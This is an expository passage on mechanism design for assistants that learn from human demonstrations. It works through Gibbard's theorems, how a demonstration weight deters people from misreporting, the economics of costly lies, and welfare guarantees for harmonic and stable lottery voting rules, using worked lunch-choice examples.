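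Even the random dictator fails a slightly stronger test, which is that there must never be another lottery that everyone prefers. Ana and Ben would both rather have arm 2 for certain, worth 0.4 to each, than the coin toss between their favourites. Gibbard used a similar case to show that adding this requirement leaves only a fixed dictator. He called mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. That seems too harsh for two people choosing lunch, who might happily take turns, but more reasonable when the decision is important and a good compromise exists.

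He also found an exception for people who are indifferent between some options. In a *serial dictatorship*, one person narrows the list down to their favourites and the next person chooses from those. If Ana's rewards were (0.5, 0.5, 0) and she went first, Ben would choose arm 2 from her two favourites, for a total of 0.9, the best possible. The rule is strategyproof but not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. It helps only when the people who choose earlier are indifferent.

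The loss from a random dictator can exceed a quarter. If the rewards are (0.51, 0.49, 0) for Ana and (0, 0.49, 0.51) for Ben, the compromise is worth 0.98 to the pair and either favourite is worth 0.51, so choosing a dictator at random loses nearly half. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found that a loss of half is about the worst case with three options and a large group, when each person's rewards run from 0 for their least favourite to 1 for their favourite. As the number of options M grows, the share of the best possible welfare that a random dictator guarantees shrinks roughly as 1/M.

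Some strategyproof rules do better, but not by much. For three options and a large group, the best guarantee from a strategyproof rule that uses only rankings is between 61.6 and 64.1 percent of the best possible welfare. Strategyproof rules that use numerical scores can guarantee more than 66 percent. But no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94 percent for every number of options, so requiring one always loses some welfare in the worst case.

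### When a distorted choice helps the group

A group is not always better off when everyone is honest. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each demonstrate one arm, and the assistant commits to the arm with the most support (the *plurality* rule), breaking ties at random.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.7 | 1.55 | 0.75 |

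If all three are honest, each arm has one supporter and the assistant picks at random. The expected total is 1.0, and Ana expects 0.33. If she demonstrates arm 2 instead, it wins by two to one, which gives her 0.45 and raises the total to 1.55. Ben gains the most, while Cleo drops from 0.33 to 0.3. Neither Ben nor Cleo can improve on the new result by switching arms.

Ana's distorted choice conveys that she likes arm 2 almost as much as her favourite, which plurality otherwise leaves out. In the exaggeration dilemma, by contrast, the assistant already had this information when people spread their pulls faithfully, and exaggeration destroyed it. Ana loses 0.05 each time she pulls arm 2 while the assistant watches. If demonstrations counted for enough to deter her, the group would get the random pick, with an expected total of 1.0.

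With three people and three arms, Ana can gain by switching only if the other two support different arms and one of these is her second favourite. The three-way tie is always worth 1/3 to her because her rewards sum to 1, so she gains by switching whenever her second-best arm is worth more than 1/3. If all possible sets of rewards are equally likely, her second-best arm is worth more than 1/3 in one third of them. Fickinger and colleagues found the same share to be manipulable when the demonstration itself brings no reward.

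However, a switch that benefits Ana may not benefit the others. Suppose her rewards stay the same, but Ben's are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and Cleo's are (0.3, 0, 0.7). The honest demonstrations are the same as before, and Ana has the same reason to switch. But arm 2 is now worth only 0.85 to the group, so her switch lowers the group's total from an expected 1.0 to 0.85.

Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, asked which effect is stronger in larger groups. In their model, everyone starts with an honest plurality vote. People then change their votes one at a time, each making the switch that helps them most at that moment, until nobody wants to switch. A person's reward depends only on where they rank the winning option. If all rankings are equally likely, the strategic winner gives higher expected welfare than the honest one, mainly because when two options are nearly tied, supporters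 of the others switch to whichever of the two they prefer. The option that would win a head-to-head vote then wins, whereas an honest plurality vote leaves the result to the tie-break. The expected gain in total welfare is of constant order however large the group is, so each person's share becomes small as the group grows.

In the worst case, the loss in total welfare grows in proportion to the number of people. In a version of the construction behind this result, 32 people each get 0.6 from their first choice, 0.4 from their second and nothing from their third.

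| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Arm 1 | Arm 3 | Arm 2 |
| 11 | Arm 2 | Arm 1 | Arm 3 |
| 4 | Arm 3 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| 6 | Arm 3 | Arm 2 | Arm 1 |

If everyone is honest, arms 1 and 2 tie with 11 votes each. If ties go to arm 1, it wins, and it is worth 12.6 to the group. The ten supporters of arm 3 see that their favourite is one vote short, so they start switching to whichever of the other two they prefer. Six of them prefer arm 2 and four prefer arm 1, so arm 2 wins in the end. It is worth only 9.0 to the group, 29 percent less than arm 1. Arm 2 narrowly beats arm 1 head to head, but most people who prefer arm 1 get nothing from arm 2, while those whose favourite is arm 2 still like arm 1 quite well. The strategic votes show which of the two arms people prefer, but not by how much.

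The optimistic average also depends on assuming that all rankings are equally likely, which Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, describe as widely considered implausible. They replaced this assumption with a family of populations in which two of the three options are usually close to a tie. One large group ranks the options 1, 2, 3, and an equally large group ranks them 2, 3, 1. Everyone else puts option 3 first, and they are evenly split over the order of the other two. In a large electorate with an even number of voters, strategic voting lowers expected welfare if each large group makes up more than 40 percent of the population, and raises it if each makes up less. With an odd number of voters, it raises expected welfare in both cases, so adding one voter can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Kavner and Xia also describe earlier experiments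 on the question, with simulated and human voters, as inconclusive.

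## When the cost of a bad choice keeps people honest

Gibbard's theorems leave open one way to keep Ana honest, because she also has to eat the lunches she demonstrates. Fickinger and colleagues worked out how much those lunches must matter to her before a false pull (choosing an arm she likes less than her favourite) leaves her worse off, however it affects the assistant's later choice.

### Weighing a demonstration against its effect

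In the later of the two 2020 papers, Fickinger and colleagues write what a person tries to maximise as

U_h = β · R_h(demonstration) + R_h(assistant's action)

The *demonstration weight* β measures how much the reward from a person's own demonstration counts relative to the reward from what the assistant does afterwards. At β = 0, only the assistant's later choices count, so a demonstration is just a vote on what the assistant should do. Suppose Ana picks one lunch place and eats there every day while the assistant watches. If all lunches count equally, β is the number of lunches she demonstrates divided by the number the assistant then chooses, so it falls as the assistant chooses more lunches. β is also higher for someone who leaves the office next month than for someone who will stay for ten years, because the person leaving has less at stake in the assistant's choices.

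Let C be the highest reward any arm gives anyone, and let the lowest be 0. (Fickinger and colleagues write M for this maximum, but here M is the number of arms.) Suppose each person demonstrates one arm and the assistant then acts once. At best, a false demonstration moves the assistant from an arm worth 0 to that person to one worth C. If all rewards are whole numbers, the person loses at least 1 point on the demonstration itself, and this loss is weighted by β. So nobody can gain by a false demonstration if β > C. If rewards can be fractions, the smallest possible loss is the *gap* ε between a person's best arm and their next best, and the condition becomes β > C/ε.

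Ana's rewards are (0.6, 0.4, 0), so her gap is 0.2 and her threshold is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If she has to stick to one place, she has no reason to choose a false one as long as she demonstrates more than three lunches for each lunch the assistant chooses.

The argument makes no assumption about how the assistant uses the demonstrations. Ana would be honest even if the assistant always picked the least popular arm. Fickinger and colleagues call a setting *collegial* if people get enough of their reward through their own actions for this to hold. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorems, which assume that people can have any preferences over the possible results. Here the result includes the demonstration, and above the threshold everyone's preferences put their own demonstration first.

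Strictly, the paper's claim that everyone has a dominant strategy above the threshold requires each person to have a single favourite arm. If Ana's rewards were (0.5, 0.5, 0), she could pull arm 1 or arm 2 without losing anything, and the better choice would depend on what the others do. Both pulls would be honest, but she would have no dominant strategy, however large β is.

### Demonstrations with several steps

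Fickinger and colleagues state these thresholds for demonstrations that can have many steps, but their maximum applies to the reward from a single step. A person can change one step of a demonstration and lose as little as 1 point, while the assistant's sequence of actions may improve by up to C points per step. With T steps, the simple argument therefore requires β > T × C.

The lower threshold can fail. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each demonstrate ten lunches, and the assistant then chooses the next ten. It counts only each person's tenth demonstration as a vote, and arm 3 wins ties. Ana's rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so C = 2, and β is 3. On the last day, Ben pulls arm 2 and Cleo pulls arm 3. If Ana always pulls arm 1, the vote is a three-way tie and she gets arm 3 for the next ten days, for a total of 3 × 20 + 0 = 60. If she switches to arm 2 on the last day, arm 2 wins and her total is 3 ×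 19 + 10 = 67. If Ben had also pulled arm 3, the same switch would have lowered her total by 3. Ana therefore has no dominant strategy, even though β is greater than C.

With fractional rewards, the gap must also be measured between whole demonstrations. Suppose a robot can take a route worth 1 and then 0.5, or another worth 0.9 and then 0.59. The two highest single-step rewards differ by 0.1, but the routes' totals differ by only 0.01. This alone would make the threshold based on single steps ten times too low.

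Neither problem affects the basic idea, and both disappear when a demonstration is a single choice. But they show how quickly the required β can rise in tasks with many steps. In the paper's simulations on a small grid, honesty became the better strategy at a β of around 100.

### How many pulls are enough

Ana can eat at different places on different days, so she may be able to mislead the assistant with a single lunch that misrepresents her preferences. The number of such lunches she needs depends on the assistant's rule.

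In the earlier 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues analyse a rule that makes this number large. Each person pulls T times. The assistant takes the arm that a person has pulled most often as that person's vote, then pulls the arm with the most votes once. To change her vote from arm 1 to arm 2, Ana must pull arm 2 at least as often as arm 1, so at least half her pulls must be false. She loses at least εT/2 and gains at most C. Changing her vote therefore can't pay if

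T > 2C/ε

For Ana this is 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, so seven pulls are enough. With seven pulls, she would need four false ones to change her vote. She would lose 0.8 on those four, which is more than she could gain from changing the assistant's choice, since any change is worth at most 0.6 to her.

Adding up everyone's pulls gives much weaker protection. In the earlier case where Ben always pulled arm 2 and Cleo always pulled arm 3, 20 times each, Ana could break the tie with one false pull. That pull loses her 0.2 and raises the value of each later lunch from 0.33 to 0.4, so she comes out ahead once the assistant chooses more than three lunches. If the assistant instead goes by each person's most-pulled arm, she needs 11 false pulls, which lose her 2.2, so she comes out ahead only if it chooses more than 33 lunches. More demonstrations would raise this number, but under the adding rule one false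 pull would still be enough.

The 2C/ε bound assumes that the assistant acts only once. If it acts K times, a person can gain up to K × C by changing their vote, and the bound becomes 2KC/ε. Ana would have to demonstrate more than six lunches for every lunch the assistant chooses. If the assistant chose lunch for a year of 250 working days, she would need over 1,500 demonstrations, which would take more than six years at one per working day. Fickinger and colleagues note that as T goes to infinity, honesty becomes a dominant strategy for all possible rewards, but that result also assumes that the assistant acts only once.

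The bound is conservative, because a false vote can't make Ana's favourite win. At most, it gains her 0.4 by replacing arm 3 with arm 2, so four demonstrations per later lunch are enough. If the assistant breaks ties at random, her expected gain is at most 0.2, and two are enough. However, the assistant would need to know her rewards to calculate these numbers.

The derivation also ignores that people can react to one another. In the bandit model, everyone sees every pull and gets a reward from it. Suppose Ben plans to pull arm 1 on all seven of his turns if Ana starts with arm 2, and arm 3 otherwise. By starting with arm 2, Ana would give up 0.2 on her first pull and gain 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 from Ben's pulls. A dominant strategy has to be best against any plan, even one that Ben has little reason to make. The bound therefore holds only if nobody can respond to anyone else's demonstrations, for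 instance because the assistant collects them separately.

Making the assistant learn more slowly could also help. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, studied a learner that deals repeatedly with one person whose rewards it doesn't know. The person may choose badly now to mislead the learner, but values each round at only γ times the round before. If the learner waits D rounds before it reacts to anything and rewards are at most 1, misleading it can gain the person at most

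γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

Suppose Ana values each lunch 10 percent less than the one before. Her rewards are at most 0.6, so a delay of 33 lunches is enough to make every false pull a loss. If she discounts by only 1 percent, the delay has to be 568 lunches, more than two working years. Delay therefore works well only against impatient people.

### Who can still gain

Even a modest β removes much of the incentive to distort. Fickinger and colleagues showed this for the plurality rule with three people and three arms, where a person can gain only by breaking a three-way tie in favour of their second choice.

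Let *a* be Ana's reward from her favourite and *b* her reward from her second choice. If she is honest, she gets βa from her demonstration and 1/3 on average from the three-way tie. If she switches to her second choice, it wins, and she gets βb + b. Switching therefore pays if

(1 + β)b > βa + 1/3

When β = 0, people only announce an arm, and this condition reduces to the earlier one, b > 1/3. When β = 1, it becomes 2b > a + 1/3.

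Since a person's three rewards sum to 1, every possible set of rewards is a point in an equilateral triangle with one corner for each arm. The second-highest reward is above 1/3 when at least two rewards are above 1/3. The points where arms 1 and 2 both give more than 1/3 form a smaller triangle with sides one third as long, and so one ninth of the area. Each of the three pairs of arms has such a triangle, and together they cover a third of the large triangle.

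When β = 1 and the two highest rewards are 1/3 + u and 1/3 + v, switching pays if the smaller of u and v is more than half the larger. Each small triangle has one corner at the centre of the large one, where all three rewards are equal. The ratio of u to v is constant along any straight line from that corner, so the condition holds in the same fraction of the small triangle as of its opposite side. Along that side, u/(u + v) runs from 0 to 1, and the condition holds between 1/3 and 2/3. It therefore holds in a third of each small triangle, and in a ninth of all possible rewards overall.

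The same calculation for any β gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β).

| Demonstration weight β | Share of possible rewards with which a person can gain by switching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.17% |

The later 2020 paper gives the first two of these shares. The earlier paper gives one ninth as the share of rewards that are manipulable by announcing but not by demonstrating. By this derivation, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and one ninth is the share still manipulable by demonstrating.

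The people who can still gain by distorting their choices are those who barely prefer their favourite to their second choice. Ana, from the earlier plurality example, is one of them. Her rewards were (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), and her switch to arm 2 raised the group's expected total by 0.55. She would still switch at β = 1, because 0.9 is more than 0.83, but not once β exceeds about 2.3, and the group would then lose this gain. Her decision depends on what she would lose by switching, not on how it affects the others.

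### What the group pays for honesty

The most serious objection is that people are honest here because the assistant does so little. Suppose Ana and Ben each demonstrate six lunches for every one the assistant chooses, so the assistant chooses one lunch in thirteen. Each demonstrated lunch is worth 0.6 to the pair, because they both choose their favourites. Even if the assistant always chose the compromise, worth 0.8, the average would be (12 × 0.6 + 0.8)/13, or about 0.62, compared with 0.6 if they had taken turns without an assistant.

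This is less of a problem if people would have made the choices anyway. Ana and Ben have to eat, and if the assistant can learn from years of ordinary lunches, they lose nothing by demonstrating. But the condition still limits how long the assistant can then act for them. An assistant that runs for ten years after one month of demonstrations has a very low β, and this is closer to how people would want to use one.

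Honest pulls also reveal only people's favourites, so the assistant can still miss a compromise that nobody demonstrates. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations show "only one mode of the reward function". A high β makes the problem worse, because it also discourages people from giving up reward to teach the assistant something useful. The person making paperclips, who gave up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 later, would stop teaching if β were above 205.

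Small gaps are also a problem, because the bound has to cover the person with the smallest gap, and that gap is likely to be smaller in a larger group. If all sets of rewards for three arms are equally likely, the chance that a person's gap exceeds *g* is (1 − g)². The median of the smallest gap is then about 0.034 among ten people and about 0.0035 among a hundred. With C = 1, the required number of pulls each rises from about 60 to almost 600.

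The bound may not need to cover everyone, though. With just over 20 pulls each, it already covers people with a gap of at least 0.1, who make up 81 percent of the total under the same assumption. The rest are close to indifferent between their top two arms, so a vote for the second only slightly misrepresents their preferences. A few such votes can still change the result for people who care a lot.

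Finally, the cost has to fall specifically on false demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist comments. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That seems plausible, but those consequences would fall on anyone who sent an offensive message, sincere or not, whereas a false pull hurts only someone who dislikes the arm.Such consequences would silence people with unpopular preferences as well as pranksters. Some settings also have no natural cost. For example, someone paid to compare two answers from a language model usually loses nothing by marking the worse one as better.

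### What economists know about costly lies

Economists had studied costly lies before anyone applied the idea to assistants. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and reports it to a receiver, who then takes an action. The sender wants the receiver to believe the number is higher than it is, but lying has a cost that grows faster and faster with the size of the lie. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, however high the cost. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so an honest report would make the number seem lower than it is. Senders with high numbers run out of room to exaggerate and make the same claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. As the cost rises without limit, the reports approach the truth.

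The thermostat shows why no finite penalty is enough to keep people honest when they can exaggerate by any amount. If Ana honestly demonstrates 20 degrees and Ben exaggerates his favourite by *d* degrees, he loses d² points for each day he demonstrates and gains d − d²/4 for each day the assistant runs the room. Whatever β is, a small enough exaggeration gains him more than it loses. With a continuous dial, his best exaggeration is 2/(4β + 1) degrees, which is 2 degrees at β = 0, 0.4 at β = 1 and about 0.05 at β = 10. If the dial has only whole degrees, his smallest lie is one degree, which loses him 1 point per day he demonstrates and gains him 0.75 per day the assistant runs the room, so he stays honest once β exceeds 0.75. Arms have thresholds for the same reason, because there are gaps between them and a person can't lie by an arbitrarily small amount.

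Costly lies also undermine the revelation principle, the argument that any result a procedure can achieve can also be achieved with honest reports. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example in which Pam sells Beth crates of fresh, decent or rotten produce. Beth wants to accept only the fresh and decent crates, but she can judge them only by their appearance. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. Pam can use dyes and scents to make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30.

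If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam disguises rotten crates as decent and makes a profit of 10. Beth does better if she accepts only crates that look fresh. Pam then disguises the decent ones as fresh, which still leaves her 10, but not the rotten ones, because that would cost her 30, more than the sale is worth. Beth gets exactly the crates she wants, and no rule under which Pam leaves all her crates undisguised can achieve this.

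The same can happen with lunches. Suppose an assistant wants to give a benefit worth 0.4 to a colleague, Dev, whose rewards are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), but not to Ana, and it can tell them apart only by which arms they pull. If it rewards people who pull Dev's favourite, arm 2, Ana will pull it too, because she loses only 0.2. If it rewards people who pull arm 3, Dev loses 0.1 and Ana would lose 0.6. The assistant can therefore separate them only by getting Dev to distort his choice. So when β is high enough to matter but too low to stop all distortion, a designer who considers only rules that keep people honest may miss the best rule.

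Kephart worked out when this can't happen. If the designer can make payments, it can't happen as long as a direct lie never costs more than a chain of two lies. Pam's costs don't meet this condition, since making rotten produce look fresh costs 30 directly, but passing rotten off as decent and then decent off as fresh costs only 20 in total. Without payments, the condition is stricter. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) published a later version in a journal under the same title.

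Whether the principle fails is partly a matter of definition. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) argues that Myerson's 1982 version does apply to costly misreporting. Kephart accepts that it holds in a weak sense, since Pam could first say truthfully, at no cost, what is in the crate, and Beth could then tell her how to make it look. But this doesn't help Beth decide which appearance to ask for, and in general that problem is computationally hard. Kephart's point seems more useful to someone designing an assistant.

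Some economists have tried to limit lying by changing how decisions respond to the data. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a decision-maker, such as a search engine, that relies on data people can inflate. People differ in how easily they can do this, so the decision-maker can't simply subtract the exaggeration. The more weight it puts on the data, the more people inflate them and the less informative the data become. In one illustration, a decision-maker that keeps adjusting to the latest data settles on a weight of 0.7, but its decisions would be more accurate at 0.6. At that lower weight people exaggerate less, so the data become more reliable and seem to justify a weight of 0.75. To stay at 0.6, the decision-maker has to commit in advance to ignoring part of what it could learn. For the thermostat, this might mean moving the temperature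 only part of the way from a default towards the midpoint of the demonstrations.

In a large group, each person's influence can be reduced without giving the assistant less to do. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) combines two procedures. Most of the time, a planner picks an option at random, strongly favouring options with high welfare, but no single person can change any option's probability by more than a factor of e^δ. A lie then changes a person's expected reward by less than 2δ. Because this leaves people almost indifferent between lying and honesty, the second procedure gives them a reason to be honest. With a small probability *q*, the planner ignores welfare, draws an option at random and holds people to the choices their reports imply. Honesty is a dominant strategy if *q* times the expected loss from lying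 in this draw is at least 2δ.

In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person attends whichever of the two they prefer. Occasionally the government draws the two at random and assigns people according to their reported rankings. Someone who has falsely ranked their second choice last may then end up in the programme they like least. Because any pair can be drawn, lying about any pair carries this risk, which gives people a reason to report their whole ranking honestly. If the programmes are worth 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to each person, the settings in the proof start to work at about 440 people. But the government must draw at random at least one time in ten unless there are more than about 31,000 people, so the method is no help to a group the size of an office.

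## A rule that draws out whole rankings, and the welfare it guarantees

Even if Ana and Ben choose honestly because bad choices would lose them reward, neither of them ever pulls arm 2, their best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore end both of their 2020 papers with a rule that gets people to pull every arm, in order of preference. Each person gets the reward from an arm only the first time they pull it, so after pulling their favourite, they do best by pulling their second choice.

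### The rule step by step

With M arms, the assistant watches for up to M rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Each person in turn picks an arm.
2. If this person has not picked the arm before, the assistant carries out the pull and adds 1/t to the arm's score, where t is the number of the round. If they have, nothing happens, and their points for the round are lost.
3. Once everyone has picked, the assistant stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and commits to a random arm, with equal chances for all.

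If the assistant gets through all M rounds, it draws the final arm by lottery, with each arm's chance proportional to its score.

The chance of getting through one round is 2^(−1/M), so the chance of getting through all M is (2^(−1/M))^M = 1/2. The assistant therefore picks a random arm half the time and uses the score lottery the other half. With three arms, it stops after each round with a probability of about 0.21. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues give the probability of a random choice as 2^(−1/M), which looks like a slip. With three arms, that probability would be about 0.79 a round, and the assistant would reach the score lottery less than 1 percent of the time.

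Ana's rewards are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and Ben's are (0, 0.4, 0.6). If both pull the arms in their true order, the result is as follows.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from Ana | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Points from Ben | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Chance in the score lottery | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| Chance overall | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The expected total is about 0.66, compared with 0.8 for arm 2 and 0.6 for either favourite. Choosing an arm blindly would do slightly better, at 0.67. The scoring puts the compromise at a disadvantage, because two second places earn fewer points than a first and a last place. Ana also loses reward while the assistant watches. Her own pulls over three rounds bring her 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1, while three pulls of her favourite would have brought her 1.8.

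### Why an honest order pays

Suppose for now that everyone pulls all the arms. Each person then hands out 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M points, so the total is the same whatever order they choose. With two people and three arms, it is 11/3. Ana's points contribute (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/3) / (11/3), or about 0.22, to her expected reward from the score lottery. If she swapped her first two arms, they would contribute about 0.19. Ben's points contribute separately, so nothing he does changes this comparison. Putting any two arms in the wrong order gives more points to the arm she likes less, which lowers her expected reward.

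The lottery is essential. If the assistant chose the arm with the highest score, arms 1 and 3 would tie, and Ana could expect 0.3 from a coin toss between them. Pulling arm 2 first would raise its score to 1.5, so it would win and give her 0.4.

The score lottery is equivalent to drawing one person at random and giving them their first choice with probability 6/11, their second with probability 3/11 and their third with probability 2/11. Only the person drawn affects the outcome, so this is a mixture of unilateral rules, which Gibbard's theorem allows. Any points that fall from one place to the next would give people the same reason to rank honestly. The rule gives 1/t points to the choice in place t because this provides the welfare guarantee.

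Fickinger and colleagues also rely on people discounting the future. If Ana valued all rounds equally and was sure to play them all, her own pulls would bring her a total of 1 in any order. Discounting gives her a reason to take the best arm first, so both the demonstrations and the lottery reward the honest order. The random stop has the same effect on a perfectly patient person, because the later rounds may never happen. With three arms, Ana can expect about 0.92 from her own pulls if she starts with arm 1 and 0.88 if she starts with arm 2.

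### What the workshop papers leave unproved

The earlier paper refers to an appendix with the full algorithm and a proof that people will reveal their true rankings, but the version posted online omits it. The later paper includes the algorithm and states the welfare guarantee, but has a sentence mentioning discounting and recent work on voting in place of a proof.

The missing proof matters because the algorithm as printed gives people a reason not to finish their rankings. Suppose Ana picks arm 1 again in the third round. Arm 3 then doesn't get her last third of a point, and she loses nothing because that arm is worth 0 to her. The scores are now 4/3, 1 and 1. Her expected reward from the score lottery rises from 0.33 to 0.36, and Ben's falls from 0.33 to 0.30. The argument for honesty assumed a fixed total of points, but Ana's repeated pick changes the total.

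In the lottery, a person gains by withholding points from any arm that is worth less to them than the lottery as a whole. The gain is small in a large group, at most about 0.002 with a hundred people and three arms, so only people who get almost nothing from their last arm would bother. With a long list of arms, though, most people probably have several that give them almost nothing.

It seems the assistant could repair this simply by sharing each person's unused points equally, at the end, among the arms that person never pulled. Arm 3 would then get Ana's last third of a point anyway, the total would be constant again, and the honest order would be best. This still assumes that people can't react to one another's pulls, which is doubtful when they take turns and everyone can watch.

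### How much welfare the rule guarantees

For a rule that uses chance, the welfare ratio compares the best arm with what the group can expect on average:

max over all rewards R of [ max_a Σ_h R_h(a) ] / [ E Σ_h R_h(chosen arm) ]

For Ana and Ben's actual rewards, the ratio is 0.8/0.66, or about 1.2. The earlier paper's definition also assumes that each person responds to the assistant in whatever way is best for them, so its ratio includes any harm from distorted choices. Both papers claim that the ratio grows no faster than √(M log M).

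This bound comes from *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015). They studied a voting rule that chooses an option uniformly at random half the time and otherwise draws one with probability proportional to its *harmonic score*. An option gets 1/k points for each person who ranks it in place k. If people pull the arms in their true order of preference, the assistant's rule matches this one.

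The proof starts from the fact that an arm in place k on someone's list is worth at most 1/k to them. The k − 1 arms above it are worth at least as much, and all the rewards sum to 1. An arm's harmonic score is therefore never lower than its total welfare. Now take 1,000 people and 100 arms. The scores add up to at most N(ln M + 1), or about 5,605. The proof splits at a score of N√((ln M + 1)/M), here about 237:

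- If the best arm scores at least 237, the score lottery chooses it with a probability of at least 237/5,605, or 4.2 percent. The assistant uses this lottery half the time, so the group can expect at least 2.1 percent of the best possible welfare, which is 1/47.
- If the best arm scores less than 237, its welfare is also below 237. A random arm is worth 10 on average, because 1,000 people each have 1 point of reward spread over 100 arms. The assistant chooses at random half the time, so the group can expect at least 5, which is again at least 1/47 of the best.

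In general, the ratio is at most 2√(M(ln M + 1)). The random half covers the case where people rank the best arm too low for it to score well.

This is a large improvement on the M² bound for committing to the arm with the most supporters. But choosing an arm at random always has a ratio of at most M, and the harmonic bound is lower than that only when there are at least 15 arms. For a group choosing between a handful of lunch places, the harmonic bound guarantees no more than a random choice does.

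The earlier example with 90 people and ten arms, where the best arm was a compromise worth 41, shows how the rule does in a bad case. Suppose everyone ranks the compromise second and the remaining places are spread evenly. The assistant then chooses it about 14 percent of the time, and the expected total is about 10, compared with 9 for a blind choice and about 1 for the plurality rule.

### Better guarantees, and what they cost in honesty

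No rule that uses only rankings can do much better. Boutilier and colleagues prove this with a group divided into √M equal camps, each with its own favourite. With 1,000 people and 100 arms, there are ten camps of 100, and any rule must give at least one camp's favourite a chance of 10 percent or less. The rankings don't show which camp cares, so suppose the people in that camp care only about their favourite, while everyone else is indifferent between all the arms. That favourite then has a total value of 109 and every other arm has 9, so the rule's expected total is at most 19, for a ratio of at least 5.7. In general, the ratio is at least √M/2.

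*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule whose ratio is at most 2√M, within a factor of four of this limit. This *stable lottery rule* also chooses a random arm half the time. Otherwise, it draws a committee of √M arms and chooses one of its members at random. The committee is drawn from a lottery in which, for every arm, the expected number of people who prefer that arm to every member of the committee is less than N/√M. An earlier theorem shows that such a lottery always exists.

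With 1,000 people and 100 arms, the committee has ten members. The best arm has welfare W. On average, fewer than 100 people prefer this arm to every committee member, and each of them contributes at most 1 point to W. Everyone else likes some committee member at least as much as the best arm. The committee members' total welfare is therefore at least W − 100 on average, and a random member's is a tenth of that. A random arm from the full list has an average welfare of 10. Choosing each of these two methods half the time gives an average welfare of at least ½((W − 100)/10 + 10) = W/20, so the ratio of W to this average is at most 20.

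The table compares the guarantees, assuming honest rankings. The last column gives the limit that no rule based on rankings can beat.

| Arms | Most supporters wins | Random arm | Harmonic rule | Stable lottery rule | Limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 10.7 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 625 | 25 | 20.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 47 | 20 | 5 |
| 400 | 160,000 | 400 | 106 | 40 | 10 |

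The stable lottery rule is not strategyproof, however. As Ebadian and colleagues report, Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh proved in 2018 that the ratio of any strategyproof rule must grow at least as fast as √(M log M). The harmonic rule is strategyproof and its ratio grows at this rate, so no strategyproof rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, the work by Bhaskar and his co-authors also suggests that the best truthful rules that use chance need only rankings, so asking people for numerical scores would not help much.

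Making a rule strategyproof therefore worsens its ratio only slightly, since the extra factor of √(log M) grows very slowly. But this depends on scaling everyone's rewards to sum to 1. If each person's favourite is worth 1 instead, the stable lottery rule still has a ratio of order √M, while every strategyproof rule has one of at least order M^(2/3). The gap is also larger if the aim is fairness. Ebadian and colleagues use a measure that penalises a rule for leaving large groups with little. The best rule's score grows as log M, while a strategyproof rule's score grows at least as fast as √M.

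A designer can also look for the best lottery for the particular rankings at hand, instead of using one formula for all rankings, and Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute it efficiently. For Ana and Ben's rankings, this lottery gives arms 1 and 3 a chance of 3/7 each and arm 2 a chance of 1/7. The best possible total is never more than 1.75 times the lottery's total, compared with 1.96 times for the harmonic rule. But with Ana and Ben's actual rewards, the lottery yields only 0.63, because it is chosen to guard against the possibility that one of them cares only about their favourite arm. This method also cannot be strategyproof for every number of arms, since its ratio is never worse than that of the stable lottery rule.

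Much smaller ratios are possible when preferences have more structure. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) uses a generalised form of stable lotteries to reach a ratio of 2.1248, and no rule can get below 2.11264. These figures hold for any number of options, but they measure costs and apply only when each person's cost is their distance from the chosen option. That assumption might suit colleagues choosing where to have lunch if they care only about the length of the walk, but not if they also care about the food.

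All these figures describe the worst case, and Boutilier and colleagues call their worst-case model "certainly the least practical" of the three they study. In another model, each person's reward from each option is drawn independently at random from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The best rule on average in that model is the *Borda count*, which gives M − 1 points for a first place, M − 2 for a second and so on, and chooses the option with the most points. In the example with 90 people, it would choose the compromise every time and yield the full 41, about four times what the harmonic rule yields in expectation. But the Borda count uses no lottery, so by Gibbard's theorem people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings.

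## Labellers who misreport: what the theorems on preference-based training show

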